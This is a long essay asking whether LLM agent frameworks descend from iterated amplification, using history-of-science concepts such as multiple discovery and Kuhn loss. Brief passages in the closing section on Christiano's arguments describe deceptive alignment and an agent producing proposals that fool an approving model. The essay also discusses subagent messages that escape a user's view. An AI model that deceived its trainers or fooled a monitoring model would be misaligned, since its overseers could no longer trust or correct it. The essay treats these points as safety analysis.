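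Much of the improvement came from code alone, without dividing work among models. On OOLONG-Pairs, depth 0, which uses code without further calls, already scored 43.9. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the inputs were far too long for GPT-5 alone, further calls added only a few points, and OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, scored 94.0 with the documents in a file. The strongest evidence for the calls themselves comes from OOLONG, where code without calls did worse than GPT-5 alone. The task requires judging what each entry means, and a program that can't call a model has to rely on keywords.

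More layers did not help every model. With Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the CodeQA score fell from 66.0 at depth 0 to 44.0 at depth 3, and the OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 32.0 at depth 3. Its BrowseComp-Plus score rose, but its average was slightly lower at greater depths. Zhang and colleagues blame mistakes in the code it wrote, which ruined some outputs and became more common as more calls wrote code. They also had to warn Qwen3-Coder against making too many calls, because it otherwise made thousands for basic tasks.

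Another of their experiments shows that results depend heavily on how a task is split. It used LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of connected steps. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of them. The recursive version solved 50.6%, or 65.6% when the researchers added hints on how to break the problems down. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 solved 26.0% alone, only 5.6% when it chose how to divide the work, and 32.0% with the hints. Computer science problems followed the same pattern. The problems in both subjects could be divided usefully, but the model divided them badly without help. Whether a task meets amplification's seventh condition, divisibility, therefore depends partly on who divides it.

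The algorithm has no separate step for checking returned answers. In the lease example, if one contract lacked the usual heading, the code could attach that contract to the previous one, and the top call might not detect the error. The model can write checks, but the algorithm doesn't require them. Zhang and colleagues call the best ways of building guardrails for these systems "highly underexplored".

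They also trained a small model to work this way, which most agent frameworks do not do. They ran Qwen3-Coder on 750 tasks, collected 2,250 attempts, and dropped those that scored zero or took only one turn. After removing some of the remaining errors, they trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate what the top call had done. Its scores on the four tests improved by a median of 28%. They focused on the top call because they considered the smaller questions ordinary requests that a general-purpose model could already handle.

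In the 2018 version of iterated amplification, the model that learned to split questions only produced training data for another model. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the small model that learns to split questions also splits them when the system is in use. It learns from a larger model's examples, filtered by a score, so no stage requires a person to judge what makes a good split. Zhang and colleagues also tried training with rewards for correct results, which raises other problems.

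### The reasons developers give

The most commonly given reason for dividing work is the context window. OpenAI warns of "context pollution", in which test logs and other intermediate output bury useful information. Speed is another common reason. OpenAI adds that splitting up very large tasks, such as analysing a document of several million tokens, makes them manageable.

Dividing a task lets a developer send simple work to a cheaper model, which Anthropic lists among the benefits of subagents. But both companies warn that a divided task usually costs more in total.

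Anthropic also argues more broadly that even a generally intelligent agent has limits when it works alone, and points out that human societies have become far more capable through coordination while individual people have changed much less. Christiano and colleagues also compared divided work to human organisations, but they wanted the extra ability partly so that a person with helpers could judge a model's work, whereas Anthropic presents dividing work as a way to improve performance.

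Neither company gives overseeing work that no person can judge as a reason for dividing work, though a few of their reasons come close. Anthropic lists enforcing limits on tools as a benefit, and recommends workflows to people who want a plan "you can read and rerun". It also warns that Claude favours its own findings, which is a reason to have them checked separately. Amplification also depends on a judge other than the model that did the work, but that judge includes a person. In these workflows the judge is usually another model call, though it may follow criteria that a person wrote.

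Dividing work to save context can make oversight a little harder. Details are kept out of the main conversation to keep it short, so a user who reads only that conversation misses them. In OpenAI's system for developers, the live record of a run can omit the agents' messages to each other. The developer can look up each subagent's saved history afterwards, but needs to know there is a reason to do so.

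## How historians of science explain renamed, rediscovered and forgotten ideas

Two similar designs may have a common source, or different groups may have arrived at them separately. Sociologists and historians of science have studied both situations for about a century. They have also studied ideas that are renamed or no longer credited to their authors, and theories that drop questions their predecessors could answer. Their concepts can help determine whether agent frameworks descend from amplification, because each concept implies that certain documents should exist.

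### Discoveries made more than once

In June 1858 Charles Darwin received a letter from a younger naturalist, Alfred Russel Wallace, that set out the theory of natural selection. Darwin had written an essay on the same theory in 1844 but had not published it. The American sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples. His 1963 paper *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* uses the term for similar discoveries by people working independently, at the same time or years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922.

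When people independently discover the same thing, the usual explanation is that the discovery became almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools existed and enough people were working on the problem. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both read Thomas Malthus on population growth. Independent discoverers can therefore owe something to the same source. Merton noted that many people, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, had come up with this explanation independently.

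In a 1961 article quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton made the stronger claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones made only once need a special explanation. This is hard to test, because one can always say that somebody else would have made the discovery later. The 1963 paper is more careful about inevitability. Historians know who solved a problem, but they usually don't know how many people tried and failed, so they can't say how many people must try before a solution becomes likely.

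An early publication date doesn't show that later researchers read the work. Merton described how scientists have to make a discovery again when its first announcement gets lost among everything else they publish.

People's own accounts of their influences are not very reliable. Merton's rule of thumb was that if a biography describes a scientist as unconcerned with priority, a priority dispute will probably appear a few pages later. One biographer called the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to priority, but Halsted wrote in a letter that he had anticipated another surgeon's work by five or six years. Dated drafts and letters from the time are better evidence than later recollections.

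### Tai's model: a rediscovery under a new name

In a glucose tolerance test, a patient drinks a sugar solution and gives several blood samples over the next few hours. Researchers plot the glucose readings, join them with lines and use the area under the curve to summarize the whole response. *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance* (Tai, 1994) presents a way to calculate that area by dividing it into rectangles and triangles.

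Suppose the reading is 90 at the start and 150 after 30 minutes. The rectangle under the lower reading has an area of 90 × 30 = 2,700. The triangle on top of it has an area of ½ × 60 × 30 = 900, so the total is 3,600. The trapezoidal rule, which Bradley and Petrilli, in *Servois' 1817 "Memoir on Quadratures"*, describe as something most calculus students learn, multiplies the average of the two readings by the time between them. That also gives 3,600. For any two readings a and b, with b the larger, taken a time t apart:

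at + ½(b − a)t = ½(a + b)t

Tai's model is on the left and the trapezoidal rule is on the right. Babylonian astronomers were using the rule before 50 BCE.

Several readers wrote to the journal, *Diabetes Care*, to point this out. One letter was titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". Tai replied that the method came out of a session with a statistical adviser in 1981. Colleagues had been calling it Tai's formula and wanted a publication they could cite.

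The paper contains good evidence that Tai did not know the rule. Tai checked the formula by counting the squares under the curve on graph paper, and reported agreement to within 0.4%. Anyone who recognised the rule would have known that it gives the exact area when straight lines join the readings, and would hardly have counted squares. But a statistical adviser very probably knew the rule, so even in this famous case, someone may have passed on the idea in conversation without its name.

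The name matters because people use it to find what else is known about the method. Textbooks explain that the trapezoidal rule underestimates the area wherever a smooth curve bulges upwards, as it does around a peak, and that halving the gaps between readings cuts the error to about a quarter. One of the letter writers objected that the area on the graph paper was not a "true value", since a line through a few blood samples is itself an approximation. A doctor who learned the method as Tai's model would not have known where to look for any of this.

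The corrections had little effect on how people cited the paper. In a blog post, Price (2010) found 137 citations of the paper, and a commenter found only three of a letter that corrected it. Another commenter noticed that many newer papers called the method the trapezoidal rule and still cited Tai for it. By March 2025 the paper had more than 500 citations. Someone who traced the rule only through the papers that cite Tai would conclude that it dates from 1994.

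Cook (2010), in *you can be a hero with a simple idea*, took a more charitable view. He argued that a paper with so many citations must have filled a need, and that Tai had done the medical profession a service. A follow-up in the same journal as Tai's paper supports this. Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995), in *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research*, wrote that many investigators seemed unclear about how to calculate and interpret these areas, including whether to subtract the patient's starting level first. Tai's paper gave such readers a correct formula, but it did not settle questions like that one.

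### Names that mislead

In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed the law of eponymy, which holds that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. Georges Lemaître, for instance, derived Hubble's law in 1927, two years before Edwin Hubble published it. Stigler credited the law of eponymy to the sociologist Robert Merton so that it would apply to itself. The law is partly a joke and has exceptions, but it is a useful warning that ideas are often named after the people who made them well known.

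Psychologists have names for two related mistakes. In 1904 Edward Thorndike warned about the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things differ because their names do. Kelley was concerned about school tests of "intelligence" and "achievement", which seemed to measure largely the same thing.

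The chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele's work of 1774 offers an example of each fallacy. Scheele wrote about "manganese", but Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, explains that the word then meant a mineral, manganese dioxide. A modern reader who pictures the metal commits the jingle fallacy. When Scheele combined the mineral with an acid, it gave off a poisonous yellow-green gas, which he named dephlogisticated muriatic acid. Antoine Lavoisier's followers called it oxygenated muriatic acid, and since 1810 chemists have called it chlorine. Treating these names as three different gases would be the jangle fallacy. But Scheele's name implied that the acid had lost something, and the name used by Lavoisier's followers implied that it had gained oxygen, so changing the name also changed what chemists were claiming about the gas.

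### Ideas that lose their authors or their conditions

Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when people absorb an idea so completely that they stop citing its source. This happened to Merton's own 1948 essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a rumour that a sound bank is failing, which makes depositors withdraw their money until it does fail. Most people who use the phrase today have never heard of the essay. Merton's clear writing may have contributed to this. In *On Merton's Legacy and Contemporary Sociology*, Calhoun considers that clarity one reason other people found Merton's work easy to use.

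Merton also described how the originator of an idea can lose credit for it. A writer who knows where the idea came from assumes that readers know too and leaves out the reference. Some readers then mistake that writer for the source.

A claim can also lose its conditions while still being credited to its author. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described this process in *Laboratory Life* (1979), a study of a California laboratory. One of their cases was the hormone TRF, which some of the laboratory's scientists had helped to identify before they moved there. Scientists at first hedged their statements about TRF and specified who had found what, and by which method. After researchers settled its structure in 1969, other laboratories bought TRF and used it without discussing the earlier doubts in their papers. Latour called the hedges modalities and argued in *Science in Action* (1987) that a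 claim becomes a fact or an error depending on what later users do with it.

In the case of TRF, evidence had removed the doubts. Sometimes the doubts remain, but later writers leave them out because the shorter claim is more convenient. A citation count can't distinguish the two cases, because a paper can cite its source properly and still omit the word "if". Historians have to compare the wording of successive texts and check whether anything happened in between to justify the change.

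Several groups can also share something without agreeing on what it is for. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" for this in 1989. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own purposes and stable enough for all of them to recognise. Their example was a zoology museum in Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. Its director wanted evidence about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid, but they could all work with the same specimens, maps and record forms. People later applied the term so widely that Star published an article in 2010 on what does not count as a boundary object.

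### Phlogiston: a loss of questions

A new theory can be better than an old one overall and still be worse at answering some questions. Thomas Kuhn argued this in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and philosophers now call it Kuhn loss. The standard example is phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed was in all flammable materials and metals.

According to phlogiston theory, phlogiston escapes when something burns. A roasted metal loses its phlogiston and leaves a powder called a calx. Georg Ernst Stahl, the theory's main author, saw that heating the calx with something rich in phlogiston, such as charcoal, could reverse this change. Vihalemm (2000), in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, notes that this gave metalworkers a practical way to recover lost metal.

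Lavoisier reversed the explanation. In his 1789 textbook, a metal takes in oxygen when it turns into calx, and charcoal restores the metal by taking the oxygen away. This explains why the calx weighs more than the metal did, a fact that had troubled the older theory. But the phlogiston theory had also explained why metals are shiny and easy to shape, and why they resemble one another far more than their ores do, by saying that they all contained phlogiston. Once chemists regarded each metal as a separate element, they had no explanation for the likeness. Kuhn wrote that Lavoisier's reform ended by "depriving chemistry of some actual and much potential explanatory power".

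| Question | Phlogiston theory | Lavoisier's theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does calx weigh more than the metal? | Awkward, though some chemists added that the metal also absorbs something from the air | The metal has taken in oxygen | The same |
| Why does charcoal turn calx back into metal? | It supplies phlogiston | It removes oxygen | It removes oxygen, and the metal gains electrons |
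| Where does the heat of a fire come from? | Escaping phlogiston | Caloric, a heat fluid stored in oxygen gas | A change in chemical energy |
| Why are metals alike? | They all contain phlogiston | No answer | They all have electrons that move freely |

Lavoisier's theory also had problems, which Chang thinks historians tend to play down. Lavoisier held that the heat of a fire comes out of oxygen gas, so gunpowder should not burn without air, but it does. He also believed that all acids contain oxygen, and gave the element a name meaning "acid-generator", but hydrochloric acid contains none. Henry Cavendish wrote in 1784 that phlogiston explained all the phenomena "at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory. Chang thinks one has to ask what the winning theory got wrong as well as what the losing one did.

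Philosophers disagree about how often real losses occur. Heinz Post argued in 1971 that a good new theory accounts for its predecessor's successes. Relativity gives almost exactly Newton's results at everyday speeds. According to Hartmann's *On correspondence*, Post drew on 300 years of physics and chemistry. On Post's view, the explanation that metals are alike because they all contain phlogiston would count as a loss only if it had been successful, and it predicted very little.

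Vihalemm objects to the example for a different reason. Stahl's working theory was about adding and removing phlogiston in reversible reactions, and Lavoisier's chemistry continued much of it. An older tradition of explaining the qualities of things by "principles" inside them did disappear, but Vihalemm considers that tradition pre-scientific. Kuhn's wording covers both questions that the old theory had answered and questions that its supporters only hoped to answer. Losing the first kind is more serious, so a historian needs to say which kind is meant.

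Chang is more inclined to regret what chemists gave up. Chang (2011) argues in *The Persistence of Epistemic Objects Through Scientific Change* that scientists have often been careless in choosing which objects of study to keep and which to discard. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, discusses later work in which Chang uses the phlogiston case to argue that a science makes more progress when it keeps several incompatible approaches going at once. Unlike Post's argument, which suggests that a field will recover anything valuable as it goes along, Chang's suggests that somebody may have to go back and look for it.

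### Hindsight and the ease of finding resemblances

Metals lose electrons when they turn into calx and gain them when they turn back, just as Stahl thought they lost and gained phlogiston. The essay *Lost in Innovation* makes this comparison and argues that Lavoisier's followers, who explained everything by composition, missed both electrons and most questions about energy. The comparison shows that the older chemists had noticed a real pattern, but it doesn't show that phlogiston was electrons. Nobody in 1780 could have got from phlogiston to electric charge, and Cavendish at one point identified phlogiston with the gas we now call hydrogen.

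Merton distinguished between a rediscovery, in which two ideas are essentially the same; an anticipation, in which they overlap but the earlier author missed some of what follows; and an adumbration, which is only a vague foreshadowing. He called the habit of finding precursors everywhere "adumbrationism". Democritus wrote about atoms in the fifth century BCE. John Dalton's atomic theory of 1808 gave atoms relative weights and explained why elements combine in fixed proportions. The two theories sound identical if both are described as "matter is made of tiny particles", but nearly any two ideas will match if described generally enough. It is fairer to compare the consequences each author drew.

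Hindsight also affects what people notice in old texts. Aristotle's physics baffled Kuhn until he learned to read it without later physics in mind, an experience that the encyclopedia entry *Thomas Kuhn* describes as formative. Scientists have the same difficulty with their own fields. In *Science's Imagined Pasts*, Wilson argues that doing science involves writing history. One example is the introduction to a research paper, which presents earlier work as leading up to the new result. Readers may learn more from it about how its authors want the work to be seen than about where they got the idea.

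### Documents that could settle a case

| Concept | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple discovery | Dated drafts from before either side could have seen the other's work | Letters, shared colleagues or distinctive wording in common |
| Stigler's law | An earlier statement by someone other than the person in the name | Earlier texts that turn out to make a different claim |
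| Jangle fallacy | Two names whose definitions always give the same result | A case in which the results differ |
| Jingle fallacy | One name with definitions that give different results | A single definition that both groups use |
| Obliteration by incorporation | Early texts that name the source, followed by texts that use the idea without it | A field in which nobody ever named the source |
| Dropped conditions | Successive texts that repeat a claim with fewer qualifications | Findings that made the qualifications unnecessary |
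| Boundary object | Several groups using one shared thing for different purposes | Groups that only have similar things |
| Kuhn loss | An old text that answers a question and newer ones that ignore or reject it | A new answer, or proof that the old one never worked |
| Adumbration | An early passage whose author did nothing further with the idea | An early text that draws the same consequences as the later one |

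The evidence people bring up most often is a missing citation, which is some of the weakest. Writers may leave out a source because they have never heard of it, think it too well known to mention, or would prefer not to share the credit. Whether people cited the source in earlier years is more informative. Obliteration requires that they once did, so a field that never cited the source probably got the idea some other way, perhaps through conversation.

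Independence is harder to prove than influence, because a single letter can show that someone knew of an idea, but the lack of such a letter doesn't show that they were unaware of it. The best evidence of independence is usually something the person had no reason to fake, such as Tai's counting of squares on graph paper.

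## Did the idea travel, or was it found again?

According to the rediscovery view, engineers built agent frameworks independently of Christiano, so there were no safety assumptions to lose.

### The case for rediscovery

Computer scientists divided tasks for decades before they had language models. Earl Sacerdoti's 1975 planning program NOAH broke a goal into subgoals and those into smaller steps. In 2011 a group at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge, which split jobs such as writing an article among paid online workers and had other workers combine the pieces.

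The people who worked on amplification didn't claim to have invented task decomposition. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which Christiano co-wrote, credited it to machine learning papers from 1992 and 1993. Christiano and colleagues had called their own method very similar to Expert Iteration, a 2017 technique for training programs to play board games. They claimed to be new in training a model this way without an outside measure of success. So if agent frameworks did take something distinctive from amplification, it would have to be the human-given goal or the concern with oversight, since they could have got task decomposition elsewhere.

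Christiano's own writing supports the view that the idea was found again. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) wrote that tools like LangChain and AutoGPT seemed to have been "developed and explored several times independently". He also wrote that several people independently came up with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020.

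Christiano's remark carries some weight, because someone who had been writing about such systems for years might be expected to see his own influence in them. But he was arguing that publishing information about agents would do little to speed up AI progress, and independent invention helps that argument. One of his examples, that people at OpenAI discussed chain of thought before the company trained GPT-3, is also less clear-cut because he was working there at the time.

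Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that the frameworks repeat work from a different field, multi-agent systems, which deals with autonomous programs that cooperate or compete. Researchers have worked in this field since around 1990. They had a standards body for communication between agents by 1996 and a merged annual conference by 2002, and they also studied negotiation, trust and reputation. Botti thinks "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for what this field already called agents, and that developers who ignore its results will reinvent them.

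The definitions match, but they are too broad to tell us much about where the systems they describe came from. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined an agent as a computing system that acts flexibly and autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. Claude Code fits that definition well, but Botti illustrates the basic cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting with a thermostat.

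The older field also worked on somewhat different problems. Many of its researchers wanted agents from different developers, sometimes with competing interests, to work together, so they designed formal languages for requests and replies. Claude Code's subagents all work for one user and exchange ordinary text, so engineers could build them without knowing any of those languages. The older field's work on trust and negotiation may become more useful as agents from different companies start dealing with each other. If Botti is right, developers have overlooked valuable work, but most of it is separate from amplification's safety conditions.

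### What the reference lists contain

If engineers had absorbed amplification so thoroughly that they stopped crediting it, some of the early papers should still have cited it. Prompting papers from 2022 are a good place to look, because they came out around the time of the first frameworks and used some of the same techniques. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli et al., 2022) had a model break a problem into simpler ones and solve them in order. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot et al., 2022) used one prompt to divide a task and separate prompts to handle the parts. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu et al., 2022) treated linked model calls as probabilistic programs, whose variables can take random values.

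The table compares these papers and the one on Recursive Language Models with three works by people concerned with safety. The first is the book-summarising paper by Wu and colleagues, and the second is *Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey by Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023). The third, *Iterated Decomposition*, by Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) from Ought, describes how they built programs out of model calls.

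| Work | Cites Christiano? | Cites Ought? | Where the authors place the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | No | No | Research on splitting questions, and a tool called AI Chains |
| Khot and colleagues | Only as a co-author of a paper on following instructions | No | Software libraries |
| Dohan and colleagues | Not by name, but they cite a report from his research centre | No, but they thank its founder | Probabilistic programming |
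| Zhang and colleagues | Only as a co-author of the book-summarising paper | No | Reasoning models and methods for long texts |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The 2018 amplification paper and a related proposal |
| Reppert and colleagues | Yes | Yes, their own tutorial | Supervising the steps of reasoning |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, for iterated amplification | No | Research on overseeing strong models |

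None of the four papers on prompting and recursion cites the 2018 amplification paper. Two of them also point to other sources, which is better evidence of a separate origin than the missing citations. "Least-to-most prompting" is a term from teaching, and Zhou and colleagues cite a 2008 study that used the method to help children learn to play on their own. Khot and colleagues say they drew inspiration from software libraries, which let programmers reuse small pieces of code.

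The two literatures were still close. Zhou and colleagues, Khot and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all cite a 2020 paper by Ethan Perez and others on splitting hard questions into simpler ones. Wu and colleagues say the Perez paper uses ideas similar to those in the amplification paper. A prompting researcher who looked up other papers citing Perez could have found the safety work quickly.

Dohan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, had more direct contact. They thank Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, for discussions. They also cite a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, for a suggestion about making AI systems safer and easier to interpret. But Stuhlmüller had worked on probabilistic programming before starting Ought, so the discussions may have been about that.

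### The book-summarising paper

Zhang and colleagues do cite one work that descends from amplification, but they don't mention the connection. They list "Wu et al., 2021", the paper on summarising books, as an example of a long-context method designed for a single task. OpenAI's alignment team wrote that paper as research on overseeing AI. Wu and colleagues describe their approach as "directly inspired" by the 2018 amplification paper and a similar proposal by Jan Leike and others.

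Their problem was that a person has to read a whole novel to judge a summary of it. The model they used, a version of GPT-3, could take only 2,048 tokens at a time. They handled both limits in the same way:

1. A fixed rule cut the book into short sections, and the model summarised each one.
2. The software joined a group of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarised them together.
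3. This continued until one summary covered the whole book.
4. During training, people wrote example summaries for individual steps and chose the better of two summaries by the model. The model learned from both.

At the higher levels, people judged a summary against the shorter summaries it came from, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same data from people who did read whole books would cost over 50 times as much per example. The training rewarded each step separately and didn't pass reward from the final summary back to earlier steps.

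The results were modest. In 5% of cases, people who had read the books gave the best model's summaries six out of seven, about the average score for a human-written summary. The summaries often left out important details.

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) lists three advantages of dividing the task. People can evaluate summaries faster, they can trace a claim back to the passage it came from, and the book can be longer than the model's context window. Only the last mattered to Zhang and colleagues. Their citation is accurate, but someone who knows the book paper only from that citation would not learn that it was about oversight. They would also miss its warning, which cites Ought, that how far natural tasks can be divided is an open question.

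This is the clearest case of the purpose being lost between one paper and the next. One group used the book paper to study oversight, while Zhang and colleagues mention it as an example of a narrower approach to handling long text. They don't present it as the source of their own approach, so the citation doesn't show that Recursive Language Models descend from amplification.

### A concept credited to the wrong paper

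Even researchers who write about safety can lose track of where ideas come from. Shen and colleagues define factored cognition almost exactly as Ought did, but credit it to *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes training a model to write summaries that people preferred. According to OpenAI, that work covered short posts and articles. A person can read one of those in a few minutes, so there was little reason to divide the task into smaller ones.

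Shen and colleagues may have confused the earlier paper with the book paper. Six of the book paper's seven authors worked on both.

They did keep the main condition. They warn that factored cognition assumes a task can be split into parts that people or models can handle without understanding the whole, and that some tasks have to be done in sequence. For this they cite a 2023 summary written for an AI safety course, which may be how the idea reached them. Since they state the concept's assumptions without crediting its author, counting citations to Ought would be a poor way to find out whether people still know about the problems Ought was studying.

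### Documents too long for the overseer

One passage in the 2018 paper looks a lot like a description of Recursive Language Models. Christiano and colleagues considered questions about a text too large for the person, H, to read, such as what the largest risks would be in carrying out a hundred-page design document. H would look at small parts of the document as needed and divide the question into pieces that depended on less and less of the text, until each piece depended only on isolated facts.

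In Zhang and colleagues' Recursive Language Model, the top call also divides a question about a text that it never reads in full. But the two systems deal with different limits. In the 2018 system, the person couldn't read everything, but the model X took in the whole text, and reusing that work for many questions made training about ten times faster. A Recursive Language Model deals with the limit on how much the model itself can read, and no call has to read the whole text.

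Christiano and colleagues also never tried their idea on a long text. The "document" in their experiments was a set of at most 128 facts of up to eight tokens each, or roughly a thousand tokens. Zhang and colleagues used inputs of up to 11 million tokens and worked out consequences that the 2018 paper doesn't mention, such as using a loop to make thousands of calls and building an answer longer than any one call could write.

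In Merton's terms, the 2018 passage is an anticipation, because it contains part of the later idea but was written for a different purpose. The purpose in 2018 was to keep a person in charge of a question about a document that the person couldn't read, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted correct answers about long documents.

### From Ought to Elicit

Nobody disputes how factored cognition reached one product, Elicit. Ought built it as an AI research assistant that helps people find answers to questions in the academic literature, and it became a separate company in 2023.

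Reppert and colleagues explain how Ought divided work into separate language-model calls. Suppose a developer wants a program that reads a paper on a clinical trial and describes the placebo. The first version might use one call to find the most relevant section and another to answer from that section. The developer tests it on papers with known answers. Ought's software displays every call, so the developer can see whether a mistake came from choosing the wrong section or misreading the right one, and then improve that step. Repeating this process raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on the placebo task and from 38% to 69% on a set of questions about language-processing papers.

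Reppert and colleagues still gave safety as a reason for working this way. They worried that models trained only on results might learn to deceive the people who judged them. They also expected such training to eventually outperform their approach unless someone built better tools for supervising steps.

But by then, unlike in 2018, a developer designed most of the division in advance and always had the correct answers to check against. Amplification was meant for questions whose answers nobody knew. Reppert and colleagues at Ought also acknowledged that dividing the work improved performance mostly by helping the model make better use of long texts. Anthropic and OpenAI now give nearly the same benefit as a reason to use subagents. So developers talking about context windows and not oversight is weaker evidence of a separate origin than it seems.

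It is harder to say whether Ought influenced the frameworks. It released its library and tutorial in September 2022, a month before LangChain came out, so it could have. But AI Chains, a system by Tongshuang Wu and two colleagues that let people link model calls together, had appeared earlier that year and is another possible source of both the idea and the word "chain".

Ought was paying attention to the people building such tools. Reppert and colleagues list 35 related works, including LangChain, *Decomposed Prompting* and *Language Model Cascades*. They also list an earlier system by Omar Khattab, who later co-wrote the Recursive Language Models paper, which doesn't cite Ought.

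### People who moved

Some people who worked on amplification now work at companies that make agent frameworks. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, runs Anthropic. Jan Leike, who managed the book-summarising team with Christiano, joined Anthropic in 2024. So at least some people at Anthropic knew about amplification.

But a chief executive's old paper is weak evidence of why an engineer added subagents to a programming tool several years later. An engineer could have thought of all the practical reasons in Anthropic's guides while using the product. The overlap does show that somebody at Anthropic was in a position to know the safety assumptions. This rules out the strongest form of the rediscovery view, in which nobody building the frameworks could have passed the assumptions on because nobody was in a position to know them.

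### Christiano's claim to have described agents first

In a footnote to his 2023 post, Christiano cites two of his earlier pieces. He says a 2016 discussion of ALBA, one of his early training proposals, described models trained on human feedback that solve harder problems by reasoning in steps and dividing tasks. He also says a post from early 2015 presented language model agents in "essentially the same form" that seemed most plausible to him in 2023. He admits that the 2015 post contains some distracting simplifications, and that he mentioned it mostly because he was proud of how well his picture had held up.

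Both pieces are public and came out years before LangChain, so they are much better evidence than a private recollection. But Christiano was rereading them after AutoGPT had become famous, when it is easy to notice the sentences that came true and skip the rest. He had also long seen his agents as a way to produce feedback for training other models safely, whereas AutoGPT's loop was meant to finish whatever task the user typed in.

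If his account is right, he deserves credit for foreseeing the design, but not necessarily for influencing it. He never says that the people who built LangChain or AutoGPT had read him, and in the same post he suggests that they developed the tools independently.

### How much the missing citations prove

The 2022 papers don't cite amplification, which counts against one explanation, that engineers learned the idea from amplification, credited it for a while and then forgot where it came from. These papers are early enough that they should still credit it. Some of them credit other believable sources instead. Rediscovery is the best explanation for the prompting techniques.

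It is a weaker explanation for the frameworks themselves. Claude Code, Codex and AutoGPT don't come with reference lists, so the papers are only a rough guide to what their developers had read. Much of what Christiano and Ought wrote also appeared as online essays, which researchers often read without citing. People can also talk to each other without it showing up in a bibliography, as the thanks to Stuhlmüller show.

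Better evidence may exist in the code of LangChain, AutoGPT and the command-line version of Codex, which are all open source, and in the public discussions around that code. For Claude Code, the evidence would have to come from design notes or messages from inside Anthropic.

Amplification's conditions could still matter to framework developers even if they had all found the idea independently. A lead agent can leave the purpose of a task out of the instructions it gives, whether or not its engineers have read Christiano.

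## The view that agent frameworks inherited the safety benefits

Agent frameworks could have some of amplification's safety benefits even if their builders never heard of it, provided those benefits come from working in small, readable steps. Christiano made this case in 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wrote the essay for ARC Evals, a team that tested AI agents and had to decide how much to publish. Christiano thought it mattered less than some people feared if publishing helped developers build better agents, partly because he considered such agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems".

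He had in mind agents in which language models do tasks people can understand and exchange results people can read. He was more worried about large models trained end to end, which means adjusting the whole system to improve its final results, regardless of the intermediate steps.

### Christiano's four arguments

Christiano's first argument is that an agent like AutoGPT pursues a goal through steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly. Suppose the clinic's manager asks an agent to get a cheaper lease. The agent could forge a better offer from a competitor, but a language model has learned from human writing that people find forgery unacceptable. Christiano thought even the models of 2023 would avoid such a plan, and the model's prediction of what people would accept affects every step. The argument relies on both a good base and a sound way of combining steps, because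 steps that each look reasonable can add up to something nobody wants. It also replaces a person's judgment with a model's prediction of that judgment.

He also argued that nobody has to define a measurable goal. The manager can ask for a better lease without a formula for scoring leases, so the agent has no score to exploit. This argument relies on a human giving the goal, and it fails if a developer trains the agent on a score for its results. One reader pointed out that an agent can also face a score while it is running. If one model has to approve another's proposed actions, and the developer sets the system up to get most of them approved, the system may produce proposals that fool the approver.

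Christiano's third reason was that, if dividing work makes agents more capable, people can reach a given level of ability, such as being useful for safety research, with weaker models. He thought this made deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because that serves some other goal, less likely, since he expected the risk to grow with the complexity of the model being trained end to end. The argument depends on divisibility, because the weaker models have to manage the hard task together, and on reliability, because more calls mean more chances to fail. The comparison is also between systems of equal ability, but in practice developers have improved the frameworks and put stronger models in them at the same time.

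Finally, people can see more easily what a divided system is doing, and have more places to intervene. The clinic's manager could read the instructions to the subagents and notice that none of them mentions cancellation. This works only if the written steps reflect what determines the model's behaviour. That requirement is the informed oversight problem, discussed under the third condition, faithful distillation.

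The rest of that condition doesn't apply to a framework that never trains its model, but Christiano wanted to bring training back. In the comments on his essay, he suggested amplifying a model with written reasoning and task decomposition, then distilling the results back into it. He favoured distilling with process-based reinforcement learning, which, like the narrow training in his original plan, rewards actions for how reasonable they look. He considered this about as safe as imitation and more likely to keep up with riskier methods.

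### His reservations about speeding agents up

Christiano didn't conclude that people should rush to build better agents. Progress on agents attracts investment in AI generally, which leaves less time to prepare for the risks. But he thought neglecting agents could also be dangerous, because developers might later find many easy improvements all at once.

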